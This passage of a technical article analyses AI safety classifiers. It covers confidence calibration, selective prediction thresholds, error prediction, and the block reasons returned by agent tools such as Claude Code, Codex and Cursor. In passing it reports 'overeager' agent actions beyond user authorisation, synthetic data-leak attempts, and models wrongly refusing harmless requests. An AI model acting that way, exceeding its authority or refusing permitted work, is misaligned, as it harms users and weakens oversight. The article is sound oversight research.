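Without reasoning, the stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. Chegini and colleagues suggest that this is because models state only a few different values. Suppose a model labels 30 out of 1,000 safe requests "unsafe" and gives each a confidence of 100. The operator can either block everything at 100, causing 30 false alarms, or block nothing, so no threshold can limit the false alarms to ten. Token probabilities might distinguish these requests, with values such as 0.97 and 0.993.

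These tests measure how well the scores separate the two groups, not whether verdicts stated with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Chegini and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this for general-purpose models. One study found that reasoning improved average calibration, while another found that reasoning models often remained overconfident and sometimes got worse with longer reasoning.

An operator with no access to probabilities can still check how accurate the guard's stated confidence is. If the guard gives 200 labelled verdicts a confidence of "95" and 150 of them are correct, the operator should read "95" as 75%. This corrects the average, but all 200 verdicts still have the same score, so the operator can't use it to tell which 50 are wrong.

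## Choosing which verdicts to enforce without review

An operator who can't rely on a guard's stated reasons can still choose to enforce only the verdicts that are likely to be right and send the other requests to a person or a stronger model. This is called *selective prediction*. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts that the system enforces automatically, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. A guard that judges 1,000 requests, enforces 800 of its verdicts and gets 40 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%.

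The idea predates the practical use of neural networks. Chow (1957) studied how best to design a machine that reads printed characters and can reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks, using the network's highest label probability to decide what to reject.

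### Setting thresholds from costs

Suppose a wrong block costs 1, a missed harm costs 10 and a review costs 0.3. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it is a mistake with probability $1-p$ and allowing it is a mistake with probability $p$. The expected costs are

$$\text{block: } 1-p \qquad\quad \text{allow: } 10p \qquad\quad \text{review: } 0.3$$

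Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when $1-p < 0.3$, which means $p$ is above 0.70. Allowing has a lower expected loss than review when $10p < 0.3$, which means $p$ is below 0.03. The operator should review everything in between.

| Probability of harm | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Allow |
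| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.00 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.30 | Block |

Without reviewers, the operator would have to block every request with $p$ above 1/11, or about 0.09, including many that are 90% likely to be harmless.

Reviewers may not have time for every request between the two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that, to get the most decisions right, limited review time should go to the cases closest to 50%. That no longer holds when letting a harmful request through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one. In the example, reviewing a request with a 50% probability of harm reduces the expected loss by 0.20 compared with blocking it, while reviewing one with a 9% probability reduces it by about 0.60. The most valuable reviews are therefore of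 requests that are probably harmless according to the guard's estimates.

The calculation so far assumes, as Muric and Minton do, that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives thresholds that account for reviewers' mistakes. In the example, if reviewers misjudge 5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, a review costs $0.3 + 0.05\,(10p + 1 - p)$. The threshold for blocking then falls from 0.70 to about 0.45, because reviewers would sometimes release a harmful request at a cost of 10. The threshold for allowing rises only from 0.03 to 0.037.

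#### When the guard is overconfident

These thresholds work only if $p$ is accurate. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 requests a 0.90 probability of harm, including "How do I kill a Python process?", but only 600 of them are harmful. The system blocks all 1,000 because 0.90 is above 0.70. The 400 wrong blocks produce a total loss of 400, while reviewing every request would have produced a loss of 300. The true probability was 0.60, so the system should have sent all 1,000 requests to reviewers.

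Overconfidence in "safe" verdicts leads to a larger loss. Suppose the guard gives another 1,000 requests a 0.02 probability of harm, but 100 of them are harmful. Allowing every request results in a loss of 1,000, again compared with 300 for reviewing them.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Correcting the guard's scores can also help, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) points out that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order, such as temperature scaling, can't fix a bad ranking.

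### Setting a limit on errors instead

It is hard to say how many wrong blocks are as bad as one missed harm. Geifman and El-Yaniv make a similar point about the costs of disengaging an autopilot, and let the operator choose a maximum error rate instead. Their method sorts a labelled sample by confidence and tries a threshold. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then raises or lowers the threshold and repeats, looking for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping that calculated rate within the operator's limit.

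On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the network misclassified about 6% of images. With its error rate limited to 1%, it could still classify 78.6% of the test images, and it got 0.92% of those wrong.

The method requires a fair number of labels. If $m$ accepted verdicts contain no errors, the upper limit $b$ on the true error rate, at a confidence level of $1-\delta$, is the solution of

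$$(1-b)^m = \delta$$

To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, an operator needs 299 accepted verdicts with no mistakes, and more if any are wrong or the operator tries several thresholds. The guarantee also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample. People trying to get past a guard look for requests unlike the ones it has already caught, so the guarantee is weakest against them.

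An overall error limit also treats wrong blocks and missed harms as equally bad. Given the consequences described above, an operator should set separate limits for enforced blocks and enforced "safe" verdicts, and make the second much stricter.

### Comparing rankings across all thresholds

Selective risk depends on the threshold, so comparing two confidence scores at one threshold can be misleading. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed averaging the risk over every possible level of coverage. The result is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). For $n$ verdicts sorted from most to least confident, let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

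$$R(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R(k)$$

Here $R(k)$ is the selective risk when the system enforces only the $k$ most confident verdicts. Suppose a guard gives five verdicts, and the third and fifth most confident are wrong. Then $R(1)$ to $R(5)$ are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. If the two least confident verdicts had been the wrong ones, it would have been 0.13. If the verdicts were ranked at random, it would average 0.40, the guard's overall error rate.

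If a classifier makes any errors, its AURC is above zero even when the ranking places them all last, because they still count at full coverage. For a classifier with error rate $r$, Geifman and colleagues show that the lowest possible AURC is approximately $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$.

### Predicting a guard's mistakes from outside

Some guards return only a verdict, with no probability to rank it by. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, train a separate model to predict whether the verdict is right. This correctness model receives the input $x$ and the verdict $v$, and estimates the probability that $v$ matches the correct label $y$:

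$$c(x, v) = P(y = v \mid x, v)$$

It doesn't use the guard's confidence or stated reason. The Microsoft researchers were concerned that privacy rules often prevent staff from reading users' messages, so nobody can label the messages to find out how well a guard is doing.

They tested three guards (Granite Guardian 3.1, Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b) on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, instructions hidden in documents, and harmless text. For each dataset, they built the correctness model from the other 12 and tested it on the one left out.

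The version of the correctness model that best spotted wrong verdicts was GPT-5.4 with ten examples in its prompt. It was right 84% of the time about whether a Granite Guardian verdict was correct, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. But with only two labels, predicting whether "safe" is correct amounts to judging whether the text is safe. GPT-5.4 may have done well simply because it is better at judging safety than Granite Guardian, which has 2 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare this result with GPT-5.4 judging the texts directly.

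GPT-5.4 returned no probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues tested selective prediction with smaller models they had trained. Three were fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and others were small networks that read a numerical summary of the text. With verdicts in random order, the AURC would have been between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the guard. The best correctness model for each guard lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. By the formula above, a perfect ranking would have reached about 0.06 to 0.11, so these models achieved more than half of the possible improvement over random order.

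| Limit on errors among enforced verdicts | Share of verdicts enforced, best model for each guard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23.8–36.1% |
| 15% | 37.5–52.0% |

#### Why 15% is still a high error rate

When 15% of enforced verdicts are allowed to be wrong, about half the traffic or more still needs review. In the most favourable case, 520 of every 1,000 verdicts are enforced, of which 78 are wrong, and 480 are left for review. Before this selection, the guards were wrong on a third or more of these inputs. Ordinary traffic would probably be easier.

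The single figure also combines wrong blocks with wrong "safe" verdicts, although their costs are very different. With the costs from the earlier example, blocks that are wrong 15% of the time cost 0.15 each on average, half as much as a review. "Safe" verdicts with the same error rate cost 1.50 each, five times as much as a review. The guards' mistakes were mainly wrong "safe" verdicts. On average, they missed 46–59% of the inputs they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6–10% of the harmless ones. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors are of each kind.

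An operator may also find it hard to reach the 15% in practice. The percentages in the table come from risk-coverage curves of the test data, for which the researchers had the correct labels. On new traffic, the operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, and the correctness models' probabilities are a poor guide, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 20.6%. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from observed error rates, but an operator who can't read the messages doesn't have the labels needed to measure them.

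The method also failed on some kinds of input, and none of the GPT-5.4 versions helped consistently across all 13 datasets. The paper singles out two datasets on which they brought no improvement for Granite Guardian, one of emails containing hidden instructions and one of harmless requests. The guard may already have been nearly always right on the harmless requests, in which case doubting its verdicts could only make the results worse. With Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 did better than trusting every verdict on only six to eight of the datasets, depending on the prompt.

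The rankings may also look better than they are because Faulkner and colleagues combined all 13 datasets before calculating the AURC. A model could then lower its AURC by giving lower scores to texts from datasets that were harder for the guard. Within single datasets, the best fine-tuned model scored a correct verdict higher than a wrong one about 73–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its scores are useful, but they do not cleanly separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

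For cases where even a machine is not allowed to read the messages, the researchers replaced each text with a noisy string of zeros and ones. At the 10% limit, the system could then enforce 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts without review, and less than 2% of those from the other two guards.

### A threshold that works on new kinds of input

The training that Pham and colleagues used to make UniGuard less overconfident turned out to matter for choosing a threshold too. They picked a confidence threshold on familiar data, looking for the highest F1 that still left at least 80% of the verdicts enforced. They then applied it to agents' logs and to two benchmarks with supplied policies. They did this once for the full guard and once for a version trained without the calibration loss:

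| Benchmark | Enforced, without the loss | F1 on enforced, without | Enforced, with the loss | F1 on enforced, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34.11% | 87.54 | 73.26% | 74.95 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.92% | 79.87 | 78.35% | 67.20 |
| DynaBench | 40.67% | 85.43 | 75.92% | 82.26 |

Without the loss, the guard did very well on the verdicts it enforced but sent most cases to review. For 10,000 agent logs, that would mean about 6,600 reviews, when the operator had planned for at most 2,000. With the loss, there would be about 2,700.

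We can't tell from these numbers whether the calibrated guard is better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It enforced about twice as many verdicts, including harder cases, and the other version might have done equally well at the same coverage. Pham and colleagues don't report an AURC, which would have settled this. They did show that the threshold carried over to new formats much better, so an operator can plan how many reviewers to hire.

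The benefit of review also varied. On PolicyGuardBench, setting aside the least confident 22% of verdicts for review raised the calibrated guard's F1 on the remaining verdicts only from 64.8 to 67.2.

### Using the stated reason to choose what to review

A false reason might still help identify verdicts that need review. Three signs seem worth trying: a reason that contradicts the verdict, reasons that change when the classifier runs again on the same text, and a reason that cites something absent from the text. Only the second has come close to being tested.

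#### Reasons that differ between runs

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave GPT-5.4-Nano five sets of instructions, each with a different outlook on moderation, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. With each set, the model decided whether to keep or remove 1,000 social media comments from a hate speech dataset and wrote a justification for each decision. For each comment, the researchers measured how similar the five justifications were and whether at least four of the five decisions agreed.

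They then tried to pick out the quarter of comments that human annotators had disagreed about most. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks one of these disputed comments above one of the others, with 0.50 for guessing:

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence that one moderator states | 0.61 |
| Agreement between ten runs of one moderator | 0.64 |
| Split in the five decisions | 0.66 |
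| Difference between the five justifications | 0.68 |
| Justifications and decisions together | 0.72 |

The justifications added some information that the decisions lacked. But the target was disagreement between people, and a guard can be right about a comment that divides people or wrong about one on which everyone agrees. The five moderators also had different instructions, so the test doesn't show what it would mean if one guard gave different reasons on different runs.

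Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in comments on which the moderators give similar justifications but reach opposite decisions. They propose human review for these comments, since the pattern may reflect a real conflict of values. They treat different justifications for the same decision as a sign that the decision is stable, so their proposal differs from sending every verdict with varying reasons to review.

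Matching runs also do not prove that a verdict is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers from general-purpose models to hard science and mathematics questions. In one part of the results, agreement between a model's answers reached 80% on 77% of the science entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between repeated samples was more informative than stated confidence, but measuring it took about ten times as much computation.

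#### Contradictions and missing text

One proposal is for reviewers to check verdicts that contradict their written reasons, or whose reasons cite text that isn't in the input. Apparently no one has yet tested whether these verdicts are wrong more often than others. If a classifier writes that a request is harmless and then blocks it, either the reason or the verdict is wrong, but it may not be the verdict. A block may also be correct even if the reason given for it includes a made-up quotation.

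An operator could test both signs with a few hundred labels. The test should compare verdicts with and without each sign at the same confidence, because a sign that appears only on low-confidence verdicts would add nothing to the confidence score. Suppose a guard gets 500 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, and 200 of the 10,000 contradict their stated reasons, including 40 of the wrong ones. Reviewing those 200 would catch 40 mistakes, compared with about 10 in a random 200. The review would be well worth doing, although it would miss the other 460 mistakes.

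A contradiction between a guard's reason and its verdict can stop being a useful sign of error after retraining. Training a guard to write reasons that fit its verdicts, as with ConsisGuard, makes contradictions rarer. If the verdicts don't improve as much, some mistakes that a contradiction used to reveal will now come with a consistent reason.

#### Labels for the kind of doubt

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple second model to predict when a language model makes a mistake in content moderation, as a way to choose which verdicts to enforce without review. They planned to include measures of the language model's written reasoning, such as how predictable each word was. But asking the language model for reasoning made it more confident and worsened its calibration, so they left those measures out of their results. They did not test whether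 the reasoning was true.

The moderator could answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" in place of yes or no. "Inconclusive evidence" suggests that the content lacks context, and the case goes to a senior reviewer. "Inconclusive definition" suggests that the policy doesn't cover the case and should be revised. The second model also used these answers as input, together with the token probabilities and the stated confidence, and its predictions balanced accuracy and cost better than existing methods. These labels are easier to check than a paragraph of prose because an operator can count how often reviewers find a policy gap in cases labeled "inconclusive definition".

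### What nobody sees after the threshold

Selective prediction can lower the error rate among enforced verdicts (the selective risk), but like calibration, it doesn't measure whether the written reasons for them are faithful. A guard whose enforced verdicts were all correct would have a selective risk of zero even if its reasons were unfaithful.

Reviewing only uncertain cases can even hide the fact that a guard is deciding on bad grounds. If it blocks almost every Welsh message with 0.99 confidence, reviewers never see those messages, so their corrections won't reveal the problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that selective classifiers may also defer disproportionately often on certain groups, whose members would then wait longer for an answer.

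An operator should therefore also review a random sample of the enforced verdicts, including the most confident ones, and compare error rates and review rates between languages and dialects. This review would show which of the sampled blocks were wrong. To find out whether the language caused the errors, the operator would have to translate some of the blocked messages into English and run the guard on the translations.

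## Returning the reason to a user, an agent or a reviewer

A person or agent that is blocked often has little besides the stated reason to explain the decision. Several companies now routinely send reasons to agents, but they publish little about how their classifiers write these reasons.

### What Claude Code's auto mode sends back

The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, the quick pass that selects which actions the second stage will reason about, has an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real "overeager" actions (where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised), and on synthetic attempts to send data outside:

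| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Some of the drop in wrong blocks may come from a change in the final instruction rather than from the written reasoning, since the second stage ends with an instruction to reason carefully instead of one to be cautious. The 17% is also a rough figure, because nine misses in 52 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

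In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change with a net benefit. A developer could test the diagnosis by adding "don't force-push" to the user's messages and checking whether the verdict changes. Users learn nothing from these misses, because the system gives no reason when it allows an action.

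The text that the agent receives after a block has changed. Anthropic's engineering article describes denials that return with the reason. Later, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* stated that from version 2.1.208 the reason in most sessions was the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". In its current wording, the page states that the reason usually names the rule that the classifier matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", and is not a written explanation. The user can look up the rule's full wording. A rule name gives the agent less information than a sentence would, and it can be the wrong rule, but it can't contain an invented fact about the command.

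Anthropic doesn't state when the classifier writes the returned reason. The second stage reasons before it decides, and the rule name could come from that reasoning. But the classifier could also choose the rule name afterwards to fit the block, as in a verdict-first design.

### Codex, Cursor and Qwen Code

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

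According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex passes the reviewer's rationale to the main agent after a denial. It also instructs the agent to continue only if it can find a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar classifier for the code editor Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation. Only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode interrupt the user. If the agent decides that the action makes sense despite the block, Cursor asks the user to approve it. The explanation can therefore affect whether the user learns of the block. An agent convinced by a false explanation may drop a legitimate action without the user knowing.

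Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly to find unstable verdicts. If the classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, they treat the split as a sign that the policy or the prompt is too vague. An agent blocked in one of those four runs gets an explanation for blocking something the classifier usually allows, and that explanation may sound just as certain as one for a stable verdict.

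Neither OpenAI nor Cursor states whether its classifier writes the explanation before or after the verdict. An operator can look in Codex's code, which is open source. *Auto Mode*, from the documentation packaged with Alibaba's Qwen Code, states that the reason comes from the second stage of its classifier, but not whether that stage writes the reason before or after the verdict.

### How many of the returned reasons justify a mistake

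Because most actions are harmless, even a wrong-block rate of 0.4% can produce as many wrong blocks as right ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of actions that are dangerous, but suppose it is 50 in every 10,000. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would block about 41 of the 50 dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones. So about half of the reasons it returned would be for wrong blocks.

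In general, if a share $\pi$ of actions is dangerous, $f$ is the rate of wrong blocks and $m$ is the miss rate, the share of blocks that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{(1-\pi)\,f + \pi\,(1-m)}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 83% |
| 50 | 41 | 40 | 49% |
| 200 | 166 | 39 | 19% |

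The first stage alone would do far worse. It would flag about 47 of 50 dangerous actions along with 846 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be wrong. It makes sense that Anthropic doesn't act on those flags directly.

This calculation counts wrong verdicts, whether or not the reasons for them are faithful. In the middle row, a reader who believes every reason will be misled about half the time about whether the action was dangerous, even if each reason sounds sensible.

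Operators can replace the assumption with a measurement by having people label a sample of real blocks. They should choose the labellers carefully. Trębacz and colleagues tested a reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and it agreed with 99.1% of those approvals. If users approve almost everything out of habit, the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

### Giving the reason to the main model

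Guardian-as-an-Advisor, the design by Huang and colleagues, gives advice instead of blocking requests. If the guard labels a request simply harmless, the main model receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the system puts the guard's explanation in front of the request. The explanation may warn of harm, but it may also point out that a harmless request is full of typing errors or asks for something the model can't know, such as live weather.

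Huang and colleagues measured how this advice affected GPT-4o-mini's answers to harmless requests of the last two kinds. The figures are the percentages of comparisons in which the answer with advice was better and in which the answer without it was better. The rest were ties.

| Source of the advice | Noisy requests: with advice | Noisy requests: without | Honesty requests: with advice | Honesty requests: without |
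|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.11 | 34.29 | 68.79 | 28.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.11 | 52.16 | 64.02 | 33.60 |
| GPT-4o | 39.48 | 59.08 | 54.47 | 44.14 |

GPT-4o's advice worsened the answers to noisy requests more often than it improved them, even though GPT-4o labelled requests slightly more accurately than GuardAdvisor, with an average of 91.40% against 90.52%.

Faithfulness also matters less here than after a block. If the advice is that a sentence contains scrambled letters, the main model can check the sentence and use the advice regardless of what caused the guard's label.

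This approach is weakest when the guard labels a harmless request harmful, because the main model may then refuse it. In the paper's two worked examples, a piece of romantic writing and a question about reproductive health, the main model gave a suitable answer after receiving the advice. Two chosen examples don't show how often a false warning would make it refuse. The comparison of answers doesn't show this either, because it includes only requests about noise and honesty. A tester could measure the effect by putting a false warning before each of a set of harmless requests and counting how many more the main model refuses.

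### When an agent repairs the wrong thing

Suppose an agent tries to upload a test report to its company's cloud storage, and the classifier blocks the upload because nobody has listed that storage as trusted. If the classifier gives that reason, the agent can ask for an administrator to add the storage to the list. If the classifier instead gives the reason that the report contains personal data, the agent may delete the customers' names and try again. The classifier will block the second upload too, because the storage is still not listed, and the agent will have removed the names unnecessarily.

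This invented case is probably realistic. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. An agent can't supply that context by rewriting its command, so a reason that criticises the command would often mislead it.

Agents often recover from a denial. At OpenAI, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. But this isn't good evidence that the rationale identified the cause of the denial, because Codex is also told to look for a safer path, and a sufficiently different command may pass regardless of the rationale.

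An experiment could test whether the content of a reason helps agents recover after a denial. One group of agents would receive the reason the classifier gave, another the words "Blocked by classifier", and a third a reason taken from a different denial. If all three groups recovered equally often, the content would have no effect on recovery. The experiment should measure task completion as well as safety, because irrelevant feedback raised the safety score but lowered task completion in the earlier test with corrupted predictions about an agent's actions. Anthropic could have made part of this comparison when it replaced written explanations with fixed text, but it apparently hasn't published one.

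Sometimes the classifier gives no verdict because it times out or returns something unreadable. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Claude Code likewise uses separate fixed messages when its classifier is unavailable or gives no verdict. This practice is worth copying because an agent that mistook a technical failure for a judgement would try to fix a command that had nothing wrong with it.

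### What European law requires a platform to tell the user

Users can appeal only against the grounds they know about. In the Python example, the user would argue that a process is not alive. A reviewer who considers only that argument may restore the question without correcting how the guard responds to the word "kill", so the next user who asks how to kill a process is blocked too.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to a reason. Its Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service removes, hides or demotes a user's content, cuts off payments for it, or suspends the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must contain at least:

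- what the service did, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the content
- where applicable, how it used automated means, both in making the decision and in finding the content
- the law or the contract term it relied on, with an explanation of why the content breaks it
- how the user can seek redress, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body or a court

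The Act also requires the statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and to let the user use those routes effectively. Exceptions include deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers most spam.

Article 17 would cover a social network that removes a post because a guard flagged it. It less clearly covers a chatbot that refuses a question, because a refusal is not obviously a restriction on stored content. Even where Article 17 doesn't apply, its list is a good starting point for what a message should include.

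The law requires the service to give the facts it "relied on". An unfaithful generated reason gives other facts, though it could easily appear to satisfy the list by citing a term of the contract, describing the post and explaining how the two conflict. It also defeats the purpose of the redress rule, because the user prepares an appeal against grounds that played no part in the decision. A regulator could not discover this by reading the statement, for the same reasons that faithfulness is hard to judge in general, so the service would have to test its classifier.

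Online platforms other than small ones must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. They also found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report, so carelessness may not explain all the errors.

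These checks cover only categories and totals. The records don't include the posts, so a researcher can't use them to check whether a stated reason fits the post, let alone whether it was the real reason for the decision. A platform's statements could match its annual report exactly even if none of them gave the real reasons for its decisions.

### Whether explanations persuade people to accept wrong verdicts

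Experiments outside safety classification suggest that written reasons may make reviewers more likely to accept a classifier's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They did no better with explanations than when they saw only the system's answer and confidence.

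Fluent text from a language model has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Showing people explanations for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but didn't make them clearly more accurate than search results did.

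There is less evidence about professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on professionals who moderate social media. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, which didn't change their speed. Structured explanations, which tie parts of the post to parts of the policy, made them 7.4% faster. The study was about speed, so it doesn't settle whether moderators accept more wrong verdicts when they are given a reason. Testing that would require showing a real guard's wrong verdicts to some moderators with the guard's reasons and to others without them.

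Reviewers can also fail without any persuasion. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. Still, if a company sends every block to a tired reviewer with a persuasive paragraph attached, the reviewer is unlikely to correct many mistakes.

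Attention seems to depend on what people are asked to review. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Part of the gap may exist because a plan gives readers more to disagree with, but plans also appear less often and encourage people to read them. This supports sending reviewers fewer cases, chosen by thresholds like those described in the previous section.

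### What to put in the message

For the blocked Python question, a message to the user might read:

> An automated check blocked your question under the rule "Instructions for harming people or animals". It judged the text "How do I kill a Python process?" and wrote no explanation before deciding. People reviewed a sample of blocks under this rule and found that about half were correct. You can ask a person to review this block, and they will look at the whole question.

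The exact text and the rule come first because the reader can check both. A reader who sees the question beside that rule will notice that no person or animal is involved. The moderators in the study by Calabrese and colleagues also worked faster with explanations structured this way. The operator's own software should copy the text and the rule's wording into the message, so that the guard can't misquote either. If the message gives only the rule's name, the user has to guess which detail mattered. Claude Code users have this problem when they want to approve a blocked action, because their approval has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch of a force-push. Naming the text and the rule doesn't prove that they were the grounds, so the message should say that the check "judged" the text, not that a particular word caused the block.

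A warning about timing, such as "The system wrote this explanation after it had decided", would matter most in a message that includes a generated explanation. Text written after the verdict can't have contributed to it, but it is unknown whether the warning changes how people read a reason. The warning is more useful to a reviewer than to a blocked user. An operator who doesn't know whether the explanation was written before or after the verdict should find out before sending any explanation.

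In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but seeing explanations of its predictions didn't. Seeing its confidence didn't make their final decisions more accurate, so a confidence score can't replace review. The guard's raw score may also be badly calibrated. It's better to report what share of similar blocks on the operator's own traffic were correct, because that figure takes the base rate into account.

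Reviewers should reach their own judgement before they see the guard's reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs of this kind, which make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations. People liked the most effective designs least, so an operator should expect complaints.

Some evidence also supports explaining blocks to users. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, and many of the explanations taught users the community's rules, which a message can do whether or not it gives the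 real grounds for the decision.

Of the steps that follow a decision, an appeal depends least on the reason being faithful, provided that the reviewer reconsiders the whole text and not only the point the user disputes. The Digital Services Act requires the larger platforms to handle complaints free of charge, under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. Programming agents have a quicker version. In Codex, for example, the user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer then judges the action again with the approval as context. Appeals also give the operator labels for blocks the classifier was confident about, which reviewers of uncertain cases never see. They can't reveal harmful requests that the guard allowed, because nobody appeals those, and users who believe a false reason for a block may not appeal it.
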